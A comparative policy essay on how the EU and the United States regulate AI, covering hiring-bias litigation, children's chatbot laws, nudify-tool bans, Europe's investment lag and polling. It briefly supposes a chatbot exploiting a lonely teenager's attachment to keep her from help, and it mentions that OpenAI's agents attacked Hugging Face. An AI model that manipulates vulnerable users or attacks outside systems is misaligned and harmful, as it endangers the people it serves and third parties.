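General discrimination law applies in all four cities. In the American cities, federal statutes protect applicants from discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, disability and, from the age of 40, age. They prohibit intentional discrimination and, in many cases, "disparate impact", where a neutral-looking method puts a protected group at a disadvantage and the employer cannot justify it. Disparate impact is the more likely problem with hiring software, because few vendors set out to exclude anyone.

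The federal government has largely stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases. President Trump ordered agencies in April 2025 to give them the lowest priority, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission closed its pending disparate-impact complaints that September. In 2023 the commission had won $365,000 from iTutorGroup, a tutoring company whose software automatically rejected women over 55 and men over 60, but that case involved intentional discrimination, which the order did not affect. The statutes have not changed, so applicants can still bring their own disparate-impact claims.

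Derek Mobley has sued Workday, a California company whose software many large employers use to handle applications. He alleges that employers using it turned him down for more than 100 jobs. Workday first argued that it was only a supplier. The court accepted that Workday might be the employers' "agent", since they had plausibly handed it their traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). If that view prevails, both the vendor and the hotel could be liable for a biased ranking.

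In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim go ahead as a nationwide collective action. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called the standard for this a "low bar". Workday then argued that the law on age discrimination does not protect applicants from disparate impact, as two federal appeals courts had held. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin disagreed in March 2026, partly because she found the employment commission's longstanding interpretation persuasive. That interpretation helped the private plaintiff even though the commission had since stopped pursuing disparate-impact cases itself.

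By November more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an article on a website that follows lawsuits over AI, describes two filings in which Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants. The company says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of those who joined, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data don't include it. It also says applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and the nearly 500 that had not. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

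These are one side's arguments, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates. But they point to a problem with after-the-fact enforcement, since people cannot easily prove that a program treated them unfairly if nobody had to tell them it was used. Colorado will require that disclosure but has ruled out private suits under its law. A Paris applicant is in a better position because the GDPR lets her ask whether a solely automated decision was involved and how it worked, and then sue. Americans have the advantage in scale, since a single case can challenge software from a company with more than 11,500 customers.

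Overall, the rules are stricter in Paris than in Denver or Dallas, both as written and as currently in force. Paris and New York are closer, since a Paris hotel must offer a human review but no French or EU rule yet requires it to commission an independent bias audit. It is unclear whether European fines or American damages will cost employers and vendors more, though the Workday case may settle much of that question.

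California, where Workday is based, is moving towards the European approach. Since October 2025 its regulations on job discrimination have explicitly covered automated systems, required employers to keep the related records for four years, and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. From 1 January 2027 the state's privacy rules will also require larger businesses to explain automated decisions and to let people either opt out or appeal to a human. But Zweifel-Keegan notes that an employer need not offer either choice if it uses the software only to judge an applicant's ability to do the job and the software doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many employers will probably claim that exception. The rules also apply only when software substantially replaces human judgment, so they don't cover a system if a recruiter really studies each application.

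### Children who confide in chatbots

American states were the first to act on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that offer them to have and publish a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, including referral to a crisis service. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must tell the child that the chatbot is an AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has required a suicide procedure and regular reminders since November 2025, and Colorado's chatbot law takes effect in January 2027.

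The duties towards children in SB 243, California's chatbot law, depend on what the company knows, which gives it some reason not to ask for a user's age. The law's scope is also open to dispute. According to Bot Mutiny, a lawsuit against Google over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl includes a claim under SB 243 that may depend on one of its exclusions.

No EU law in force is this detailed. The AI Act does not class a companion chatbot as high-risk merely because children use it. It requires companies to make clear that users are talking to a machine, but not to repeat this every three hours. *Article 5* of the Act, which lists banned practices, contains a rule that could be much more powerful. It prohibits AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities due to age, with the aim or the effect of materially distorting their behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant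 harm. A chatbot that used a lonely 14-year-old's attachment to keep her from seeking help might well break this rule. But a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the likely harm, and none appears to have tried this with a companion chatbot.

Europe has so far acted on companion chatbots mainly through privacy law. In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered the American developer of one, Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, citing the risk to children. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million, partly because Replika had no effective way to check users' ages. If the Parliament and the Council adopt the Commission's proposal on children's AI companions, the EU will probably become stricter than the United States in this area.

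In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry that ordered seven companies, including Alphabet, Meta, OpenAI and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. The companies must answer, but the inquiry does not require them to change their products, and the commission can run such an inquiry without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

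The commission's wider record on AI is mixed. In September 2024 it announced five cases over deceptive uses of AI, including one against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and agreed to pay $193,000. In another, Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, accepted an order not to sell such a service. In December 2025 the commission, by then under Trump's appointees, cancelled the Rytr order, citing the president's AI Action Plan. But it also questioned seven other AI companies about children, and Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Together these suggest that even this administration limits its "innovation-first" approach where children are concerned.

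Lawsuits have probably changed products more than either government has. Parents sued the developer of Character.AI after their children's suicides, and in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed the first of these cases to proceed. That November the company stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots, and in January 2026 it and Google agreed to settle with several families. Legislators were also threatening new laws, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure on the company. But its ban on open-ended chats for minors goes well beyond anything SB 243 or the AI Act clearly requires.

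On paper, the EU has the broader prohibition and much larger fines, while some American states have more precise duties in force and let families enforce them. Protection is weakest in American states without a chatbot law, where a family mostly has to wait for harm and then sue.

### The picture and the tool that made it

Fake intimate images fit the slogan worst. In May 2025 Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which had passed the House of Representatives by 409 votes to 2. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic fakes made with AI, punishable by up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can penalise those that don't. Free-speech groups objected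 that platforms in a hurry would delete lawful material too.

The EU's ban came a year and a half later and targets the tools that make such images. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, an analysis by the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, notes that the ban was not in the Commission's proposal and that the Council and the Parliament both added it in 2026.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the AI Omnibus, prohibits suppliers from offering a system intended to make fake intimate images. It also prohibits them from offering a general image generator from which users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images, unless it has reasonable safeguards such as filters, trained refusals or abuse detection. The ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent, so it excludes cartoons, medical images and try-on tools for clothes.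 A business that uses a lawful system for the purpose of making the prohibited images also breaks the rule.

Suppose a student uploads a photograph of an adult classmate to a "nudify" website and posts the result on a social network. Under the American TAKE IT DOWN Act, the student has committed a crime and the network must remove the image within 48 hours of the classmate's request, but merely running the website does not violate the act. The EU AI Act's ban applies to the website's owner but not to the student, because the act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Whether the student has committed a crime in Europe depends on national law, and a separate EU directive gives governments until June 2027 to make publishing such fakes a crime. If the student keeps the image private, neither the TAKE IT DOWN Act nor the AI Act's ban applies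 to the student.

Europe is weaker on removal. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act nor the AI Omnibus sets a fixed deadline for platforms to take these images down. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament across 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. The search linked 50 members to such material. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Eight members were depicted in fakes that were still online, and 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudify tool beside their portrait or biography. Most of the sites were too small for the Digital Services Act's strictest duties, which apply only to the largest platforms and search engines.

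The EU ban had little visible effect on its first day. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, reported that nine of the ten most popular nudify sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Testers gave ten sites a realistic picture of a woman who does not exist, to avoid harming a real one. No site refused the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. The ban does not cover images of people who do not exist, so the test does not prove a breach. But the sites seemed to rely mostly on tick-boxes in which users promise that they have consent, and a tick-box seems unlikely to satisfy a law that requires reliable proof of it.

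Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes herself, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed cameras", according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge enforcement, and one site under Estonian law appeared to have closed. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading through their services. That may work better than pursuing anonymous owners, since Mantzarlis found that the sites depend on mainstream companies such as Google and the network provider Cloudflare.

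American officials have also closed some of these sites without a specific federal ban on the tools. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of them in August 2024, using the same unfair competition law that California now invokes against OpenAI, and several went offline or blocked users in the state. Shultz and colleagues mention that prosecutors in New York State have also seized domains. Europe therefore has the stricter rule for toolmakers on paper, backed by the AI Act's highest fines, but the United States has so far achieved at least as much against them. The United States also has the stricter rule in force for publishers and platforms.

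## Whether regulation explains Europe's lag in AI

The slogan's most influential claim is that America leads in AI because it leaves developers alone, and that Europe trails because it regulates them. Europe does trail badly in building AI, but the evidence that regulation is the cause is weaker. The best of that evidence concerns the GDPR, the EU's 2018 privacy law, rather than the AI Act.

### How far behind Europe is

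The newest comparable figures come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute. They cover 2025.

| | United States | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment in AI | $285.9 billion | $20.9 billion | $12.4 billion |
| Growth in private investment since 2024 | 160 percent | 7 percent | 32 percent |
| Private investment in generative AI | $163.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $1.5 billion |
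| Notable new models | 50 | 2 | 30 |

American AI companies attracted nearly fourteen times as much private money as European ones. The growth rates imply that the ratio was under six to one in 2024, so most of the gap opened in a single year. A few enormous deals contributed heavily to that. OpenAI alone announced a $40 billion funding round, almost twice what investors put into all of Europe's AI companies that year. The gap in the number of newly funded companies was smaller, with 1,953 in the United States, 172 in the United Kingdom, 92 in Germany and 84 in France.

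These totals leave out government money. Stanford HAI counted about $20.4 billion in American public contracts and grants for AI between 2013 and 2024, and about $3.7 billion in European public contracts. The two sums don't cover quite the same kinds of spending, but they suggest public money has not made up for Europe's lack of private money.

One of Europe's two notable models was French and the other British, so the EU had one. South Korea had five. The research group Epoch AI picks the models by hand for their technical advances, historical importance or high citation counts, so the list depends on judgment and isn't exhaustive. Still, no plausible change to the criteria would bring Europe close to 50.

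Computing capacity is harder to compare. Stanford HAI reports 5,427 data centres in the United States, 529 in Germany and 523 in the United Kingdom, but warns that these counts ignore size and use. A small server building counts the same as a campus with 100,000 AI chips. The American lead in AI computing is probably larger than the counts suggest, because the companies spending the most on AI data centres are American.

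Europe lags mainly in building AI. The United States ranks only 24th worldwide for the share of people who use generative AI, at 28.3 percent, and use by organisations grew fastest in Europe and China. Anyone who blames regulation for the lag therefore has to explain why it would hold back European developers so much more than European users.

### Draghi, Apple and Meta

Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness gave authority to the case against EU technology rules. He counted about 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?* (Tomić and Dragičević, 2026) summarises his argument as one about accumulation, in which each new duty adds to the last and companies divert money from research to paperwork. Critics of Brussels often quote only this part. Draghi also blamed expensive energy, shallow capital markets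 and a divided single market, and his plan went beyond deregulation to include an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year.

Delayed or withheld products are the most visible evidence that regulation slows AI in Europe. In June 2024 Apple said it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from iPhones in the EU, and it released them there only the following spring. Meta withheld its image-reading models from the EU that summer. Elon Musk has blamed the GDPR for limits on training his AI on Europeans' posts on X.

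The AI Act was not the main issue in any of these cases. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on the power of large platforms, and Meta's dispute was with privacy regulators. The companies also had a reason to blame the rules publicly, since complaints from frustrated customers put pressure on regulators. More importantly, an American company's decision to stay away does not explain why Europe has so few AI companies of its own, and if anything it leaves them more room in the market.

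Nagrath makes a different complaint, that the AI Act costs American firms the most. American chatbots receive more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic. Of the twelve developers that have probably trained a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. She also objects to basing the maximum fines on worldwide revenue. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year, less than 5 percent of the company's total revenue, but the maximum fine for a fault in that business could be based on the total.

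This is a reasonable objection to the design of the fines, but it doesn't explain Europe's lag, because a law that mainly burdens American companies should help European ones catch up. The law could still hold Europe back if each euro of cost hurts small European firms more than it hurts Microsoft, and the GDPR research gives some support for this. But Nagrath's argument is about harm to American companies, and it relies on market shares and maximum fines rather than an estimate of compliance costs.

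### Where the cost figures come from

The best-known estimate of the AI Act's total cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that belongs to Nagrath's employer, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. In 2021 it calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost a fifth. It relied on a study for the Commission that had put the extra cost of a high-risk system at up to about 17 percent of the investment in it, and applied that figure to AI spending in general. Researchers at CEPS, the Brussels think tank that led the study, objected that the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies starting with no quality controls.

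Both groups estimated the cost of a draft that lawmakers later changed. The true cost of the high-risk rules is still unknown because they do not apply yet.

It also matters who made the estimates of the GDPR's cost. *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) collects several. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members do compliance work, used a survey to predict that the world's 500 largest companies would spend $7.8 billion on compliance. DataGrail, which sells privacy software, found that 74 percent of small and mid-sized organisations had spent more than $100,000. The most careful figure comes from economists who used records from Microsoft's cloud service and estimated that the GDPR raised the cost of storing data as much as a 20 percent tax would.

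Even the disputed €31 billion amounts to about €6 billion a year, while American private investment in AI exceeded Europe's by $265 billion in 2025. Compliance costs are far too small to explain that gap by themselves. If regulation is the main cause, it must work by deterring investors and founders, so that companies move elsewhere or never start. Economists have tried to measure this effect for the GDPR.

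### What the GDPR did to start-ups and apps

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares funding for young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Its difference-in-differences method uses the American trend to estimate what would have happened in Europe without the law. For example, if monthly deals fell from 100 to 90 in Europe while rising from 100 to 110 in the United States, the estimated effect would be a loss of 20 deals, because European deals fell by 10 when the American trend implied a gain of 10.

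In their first paper, which covered only about four months under the law, they found 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and 39.6 percent less money in the average deal. For the published version, they used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals in the EU than the American trend predicted, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31 percent for companies that relied heavily on data and 34 percent for early-stage deals. This pattern supports their interpretation, since a privacy law should do the most harm to new companies that rely on data. Some of the effect had faded after six months.

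*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2 percent.

Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages launches also prevents some successful apps. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations within a year fell almost as sharply as the number of launches. Using a model of the market, the researchers estimated that in the long run users would lose 32 percent of the benefit they got from apps. The surviving apps became less intrusive, although part of that change began before the law.

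Janßen and colleagues had no good comparison group, because the GDPR covers any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer lives. They compared Google's app store before and after the law, and found that the number of new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. A policy change at Google is therefore unlikely to explain the drop in launches, though this is weaker evidence about why existing apps disappeared. In their survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

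The study's worldwide scope limits what it can show about Europe's lag. If the GDPR discouraged developers in America as well as in Europe, it may have prevented many good apps without putting Europe any further behind.

Later researchers mostly agree that the GDPR did some harm but disagree about how much. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that European deals led by American investors fell by 20.6 percent relative to deals in the United States. Deals led by European investors fell by an estimated 13 percent, but this result was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals as junior partners to European investors, which made up for part of the loss.

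In their February 2026 research review, *Innovation and the GDPR*, Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that the GDPR was significantly reducing innovation in Europe, although they had expected to find modest effects. They also warned that several widely discussed studies had serious flaws.

The German surveys they cite on the GDPR and innovation gave different results depending on the question. In yearly polls since 2020 by BitKom, an association of digital companies, at least 56 percent of respondents have said that the GDPR made an innovation project fail or stopped them from trying one. In a 2019 survey by the research institute ZEW, 35 percent said that the law complicated innovation and 40 percent that it had no effect. ZEW's sales data showed no fall in total innovation up to 2020, though companies earned slightly less from products that were new to the market and slightly more from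 improved versions of existing ones.

Patent studies disagree about the effects of EU regulation. VoxEU's *Redirecting AI* (2025) describes research on 57 countries which found that the GDPR pushed inventors towards AI that needs less data, lowered total AI patenting in the EU and strengthened established companies. Tomić and Dragičević, who studied 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office, found no fall in European patenting after the GDPR, the EU's climate programme or the AI Act, and found that the EU had done better than the United States in AI patents. They calculated that strict regulation accounts for only about 2 percent of the gap between the EU and the United States in research and development spending as a share of GDP.

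The two findings are compatible, because European patenting could have kept growing and still been lower than it would have been without the GDPR. The 2 percent figure is more provocative, but it has limits. Europeans are more likely than Americans to file at a European office, many important advances in AI never become patents, and the AI Act was adopted too recently for patents to show much about it. A region that leads in AI patents but produces two notable models a year evidently has a problem that patents don't measure.

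### From privacy law to AI

There are good reasons to expect the AI Act to have some of the same effects as the GDPR. Both laws reach foreign companies, set maximum fines as a share of worldwide turnover, and impose costs that a five-person company cannot spread over millions of customers. Both began with vague duties that left companies unsure what would satisfy a regulator, and investors in the GDPR studies seem to have disliked that uncertainty.

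The GDPR also affects AI directly, since developers often train models on personal data. In 2024, 52 percent of the companies in BitKom's survey said the law obstructed their use of AI, up from 34 percent a year earlier. ZEW's figure for a similar question was 24 percent. Either figure suggests that the GDPR may so far have hindered European AI more than the AI Act, most of which companies do not yet have to obey.

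But the GDPR applies to almost every business that handles personal data, from airlines to dentists, whereas the AI Act puts heavy duties on a limited group of systems and developers. The GDPR also cut into targeted advertising, a common source of income for apps, and nothing in the AI Act does the same to companies that sell AI subscriptions.

The size of the investment gap is the main reason to doubt that regulation explains Europe's lag. Suppose the GDPR still reduces European AI investment by 26.1 percent, the published estimate for the number of deals. Without the law, Europe would have received about $28 billion in 2025 instead of $21 billion, and the United States would still have received ten times as much. If the estimated fall in deal size is included as well, Europe's total without the law would have been about $42 billion, double the actual figure, and the American total would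 still have been nearly seven times as large. These calculations are rough because the estimates describe ordinary start-ups in 2018 rather than AI companies today, but they suggest that a privacy law can seriously damage European start-ups and still explain only a small part of the gap in AI.

### Capital, bankruptcy, talent and energy

In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) argues that American technology companies owe their success to deeper features of the country's legal and economic system, which the EU has not managed to copy. She attributes Europe's lag to its fragmented market, weak capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and failure to attract enough talent, rather than to digital regulation.

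Among the explanations for Europe's lag, a shortage of capital has the strongest numerical evidence. Jia, Jin and colleagues cite figures showing that venture investors put about 0.2 percent of GDP a year into EU companies over the past decade, compared with 0.7 percent in the United States. Since 2013 the United States has had 137 venture funds larger than $1 billion, and the EU has had 11. This gap matters more for AI than for most industries because training a leading model is expensive. A founder in Lyon can raise a few million euros locally but may have to go to California to raise a billion.

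Fragmentation makes this worse. A company that grows across the EU meets different languages, tax systems, employment laws and rules for founding a business. Some of these barriers are regulatory, but they come from having 27 sets of national rules, and the usual remedy is more common EU law. The AI Act was partly an attempt to provide that, so critics who say Brussels regulates too much can overlook the problems caused by a lack of common rules.

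American bankruptcy law lets many individuals escape most of their debts within months. In much of Europe, failed entrepreneurs could remain liable for many years, until a 2019 EU directive required governments to let them clear their debts within three. This probably affects AI indirectly. Founders of companies that raise a lot of venture capital rarely risk personal ruin, but people who fear failure may never start a company.

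Differences in talent explain Europe's past lag in AI better than its present one. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country, many of them immigrants. But the number moving there has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, according to Stanford HAI. Using patent records, Tomić and Dragičević found that slightly more AI inventors now move from the United States to the EU than the other way round.

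Energy costs were a large part of Draghi's diagnosis. He reported that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. This is a heavy burden for data centres and helps explain where companies build them. It explains less about the shortage of European models, because chips and staff cost developers much more than power does, and a developer in Paris can rent computers in Texas.

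These causes are well documented, but the evidence that they produced the lag in AI comes mostly from comparing two places that differ in many ways at once. The argument about regulation has the same weakness. In The Regulatory Review, Rangone lists weak access to capital, computing power, data and talent, and also takes seriously the charge that strict rules deter experiments. The explanations can reinforce each other, since strict rules may be enough to deter an investor who already finds Europe small and fragmented.

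### A gap that opened before the rules applied

American AI companies received about $471 billion in private investment from 2013 through 2024, before any of the AI Act's rules applied. That was roughly seventeen times as much as British companies, the best-funded in Europe, received. Draghi found that about 70 percent of the foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) released since 2017 came from the United States.

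Defenders of the regulatory explanation reply that companies act on rules they expect. The GDPR studies partly support them. Janßen and colleagues explain that the owner of an existing app has no reason to withdraw it until the law applies, but a developer planning a new one will consider the revenue it could earn afterwards. New apps did become scarcer before the law began to apply in May 2018. However, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), the published version of Jia, Jin and Wagman's venture study, reported much smaller effects in the two years between the law's adoption and its start than afterwards.

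Anticipation of regulation could therefore have reduced European AI investment somewhat from 2021 onwards, but it cannot explain the lag before the proposal. It also does not explain the lag in general-purpose models very well, because the Commission's 2021 draft hardly mentioned them and lawmakers added detailed duties for them only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. By then OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were already well ahead.

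Britain offers a partial test of whether regulation explains the lag, because it left the EU in 2020 and has no equivalent of the AI Act. Investors put $5.9 billion into British AI companies in 2025, about 0.15 percent of GDP. The share in the rest of Europe was roughly half that, assuming that Europe's investment total includes Britain, as its count of models does. Lighter rules may have helped Britain, but it was already ahead before the AI Act, with a large financial centre and Google DeepMind's headquarters in London, and its share is still about a sixth of the American one. Britain also kept a version of the GDPR, so the comparison cannot isolate that law's effect on investment.

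### Whether light rules built the American lead

Light regulation does not seem to be enough to create a large AI industry. Canada has no general AI law and attracted $4.3 billion in private investment in 2025. Japan, whose AI law is meant mainly to promote the technology, attracted $1.1 billion, less than Belgium. China had 30 notable models even though it requires companies to register chatbots with the authorities before offering them to the public and restricts what the chatbots may say. Chinese companies received less private investment than European ones, but state-backed funds made up part of the difference, putting an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023.

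Conditions inside the United States also don't fit the claim that regulation explains Europe's lag. Most of the country's leading AI companies are in California, which regulates technology more than almost any other state. American investment grew by 160 percent in 2025, the year in which Congress refused to block state AI laws and Newsom signed SB 53. Investors may have trusted Trump to hold the states back, or may have judged that a law with a $1 million maximum penalty was no threat to a company worth hundreds of billions. Either way, they didn't need a promise of no regulation in order to invest.

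The argument is more persuasive for an earlier period. In 1996 Congress protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post, and for the next two decades American governments left online companies largely alone. Google, Amazon and Meta grew under those rules and now have the profits, data centres and engineers that AI development requires. Bradford's earlier work on digital empires credited the American model with nurturing such companies, which is somewhat at odds with her claim that regulation and innovation are a false choice. But Europe had no comparable group of large internet companies before the GDPR, and repealing its AI rules now would not create one.

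Europe's weakness in AI may also have made strict rules easier to pass, because few European employers would suffer from them. This could explain some of the link between Europe's regulation and its lag.

### What a convincing test would look like

The AI Act is difficult to study because it took effect in 27 countries at once and also covers American companies that sell there. Johnson describes the same problems for the GDPR, along with uneven enforcement, which makes it hard to know whether researchers are measuring the law as written or as companies experienced it. *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (Koski, 2025) uses a stronger design, comparing drug and biotechnology companies across countries whose privacy laws took effect in different years. If governments elsewhere adopt AI laws at different times, researchers could do the same for AI.

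Until then, the best opportunity to test the effect of the rules is the Act's division between high-risk systems and the rest. Researchers could track investment in European start-ups that make hiring software, which the high-risk rules will cover, and in European start-ups that use AI for video games, which those rules will not cover. They could then make the same comparison in the United States. Expensive energy or a shortage of capital should hurt both kinds of European company, so if investment fell only in hiring software, and only in Europe, the fall would be hard to explain by anything except the rules. The comparison would work best with companies that sell only in their home market.

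The AI Omnibus offers a second test. If fear of the high-risk rules was holding investors back, money should have started returning to European start-ups that make hiring tools after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025. Investment should then fall again as the new start date of December 2027 approaches, unless lawmakers postpone the rules once more. Researchers should count deals as well as dollars, since one very large funding round could hide any effect of the law. They would also have to choose the dates and categories in advance, because there are so many possible starting points, from the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendments, that investment could fall after one of them by chance.

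Researchers can't run such a test on frontier models because only about a dozen developers are above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, and only one of them is European. Researchers could look for developers who stop just short of the threshold to avoid the extra duties, but the most capable models are now trained with far more operations than that.

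## Whether Europeans are more cautious than Americans

Even if Europe's rules explain only part of its lag in AI, the question remains why Europe wrote more rules than the United States did. A common cultural explanation is that Europeans distrust new technology, Americans embrace it, and each side gets the laws its people want. This could mean that European voters fear AI more than American voters do, or that European lawmakers habitually regulate before anyone has proved harm. Polls can test the first claim, and the history of risk regulation can test the second.

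### What people accept from soldiers and police

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the military part of the survey behind Jungherr's argument that the real gap is between elites and the public. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). The uses differ in whether the system helps to kill and in how much it decides by itself.

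| | AI provides analysis | AI proposes, people decide | AI acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not lethal | Finding enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommending safe evacuation routes | Drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identifying targets for future air strikes | Suggesting attack options during combat | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |

The average score was above 4, the middle of the scale, for every use in every country except the fully autonomous weapon in Britain, which scored 3.89. That weapon was the least popular use everywhere. Germany and the United States ranked next to each other in overall support, ahead of just Britain and Finland. Only about 5 percent of the variation in support was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. The best predictor of support was the belief that AI benefits society.

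The survey also covered six police uses: live facial recognition, border surveillance, monitoring of public spaces, automated searches of evidence, identifying suspects by combining data, and predicting crime. The charts in Jungherr (2026), *International Public Opinion on Government Use of Data-Driven Capabilities*, seem to place Americans lowest of the nine publics in overall support, below Germans. Yet the EU has a general law restricting live facial recognition by police, while the United States does not. The American answers may reflect views of the police as much as views of AI, since Jungherr found that trust in institutions also shaped people's views.

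According to Gundani-Charumbira, where Germans were less enthusiastic than others, Jungherr attributed it to a weaker belief that technology brings a country wealth, influence and security, not to fear. This is a cultural difference of a kind, but it has more to do with hopes for technology than with caution about it.

The survey is limited as evidence about regulation because respondents judged which uses of AI are appropriate, not which rules they want, and the AI Act exempts military uses altogether. People may also approve of a use without thinking it safe. Respondents who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of military AI, perhaps because they expected rival countries to build it anyway. The researchers' checks also suggest that people in different countries may use the scale differently when all six military answers are combined, so small differences in the national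 ranking mean little. Only five of the nine countries are in the EU. The results are good evidence against the idea that Germans reject AI that Americans accept, but much weaker evidence about attitudes to hiring software or chatbots.

### Americans are at least as worried

General polls fit the stereotype even less well. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports how people in 25 countries felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans were more concerned than excited, a share matched only in Italy, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

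Small changes in wording can shift answers to survey questions, so Roser (2026) compared five recent American surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*. All five found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In Pew's, 52 percent were mainly concerned, 9 percent were mainly excited, and 37 percent chose the middle answer.

Most Americans also want AI to slow down. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 percent too slowly. Among Democrats, 76 percent thought it was developing too quickly, as did 54 percent of Republicans. According to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay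 and Sanders, 2026), about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Respondents therefore put safety ahead of innovation, whereas the Trump administration has not described its own policy that way.

People in continental Europe are less negative about AI than Americans and Britons. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* describes a survey of nearly 14,000 people by the polling company Mandate. Half of Americans and 46 percent of Britons said that AI was already having a negative effect on society, compared with 35 percent of people in seven continental countries. Between 41 and 45 percent of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more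 negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports a similar pattern in nine countries. Britain's results were close to those of the United States in both polls, as Italy's were in Pew's, which weakens the claim that Europeans as such are cautious.

A Gallup poll of 37 countries also found worry on both sides of the Atlantic. In 34 of the countries, more adults felt positive than negative about AI (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries where many use AI every day tended to fear more for the future, a pattern Gallup named the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

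This evidence alone is not enough to dismiss the claim about voters. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so opinion in 2026 can't have caused it. American opinion has also changed since then. In 2021, 37 percent of Americans told Pew they were mainly concerned about AI, compared with 52 percent in 2026. The AP-NORC poll may also reflect a recent event, since it came about two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A fair test would need comparable European and American polls from before 2021.

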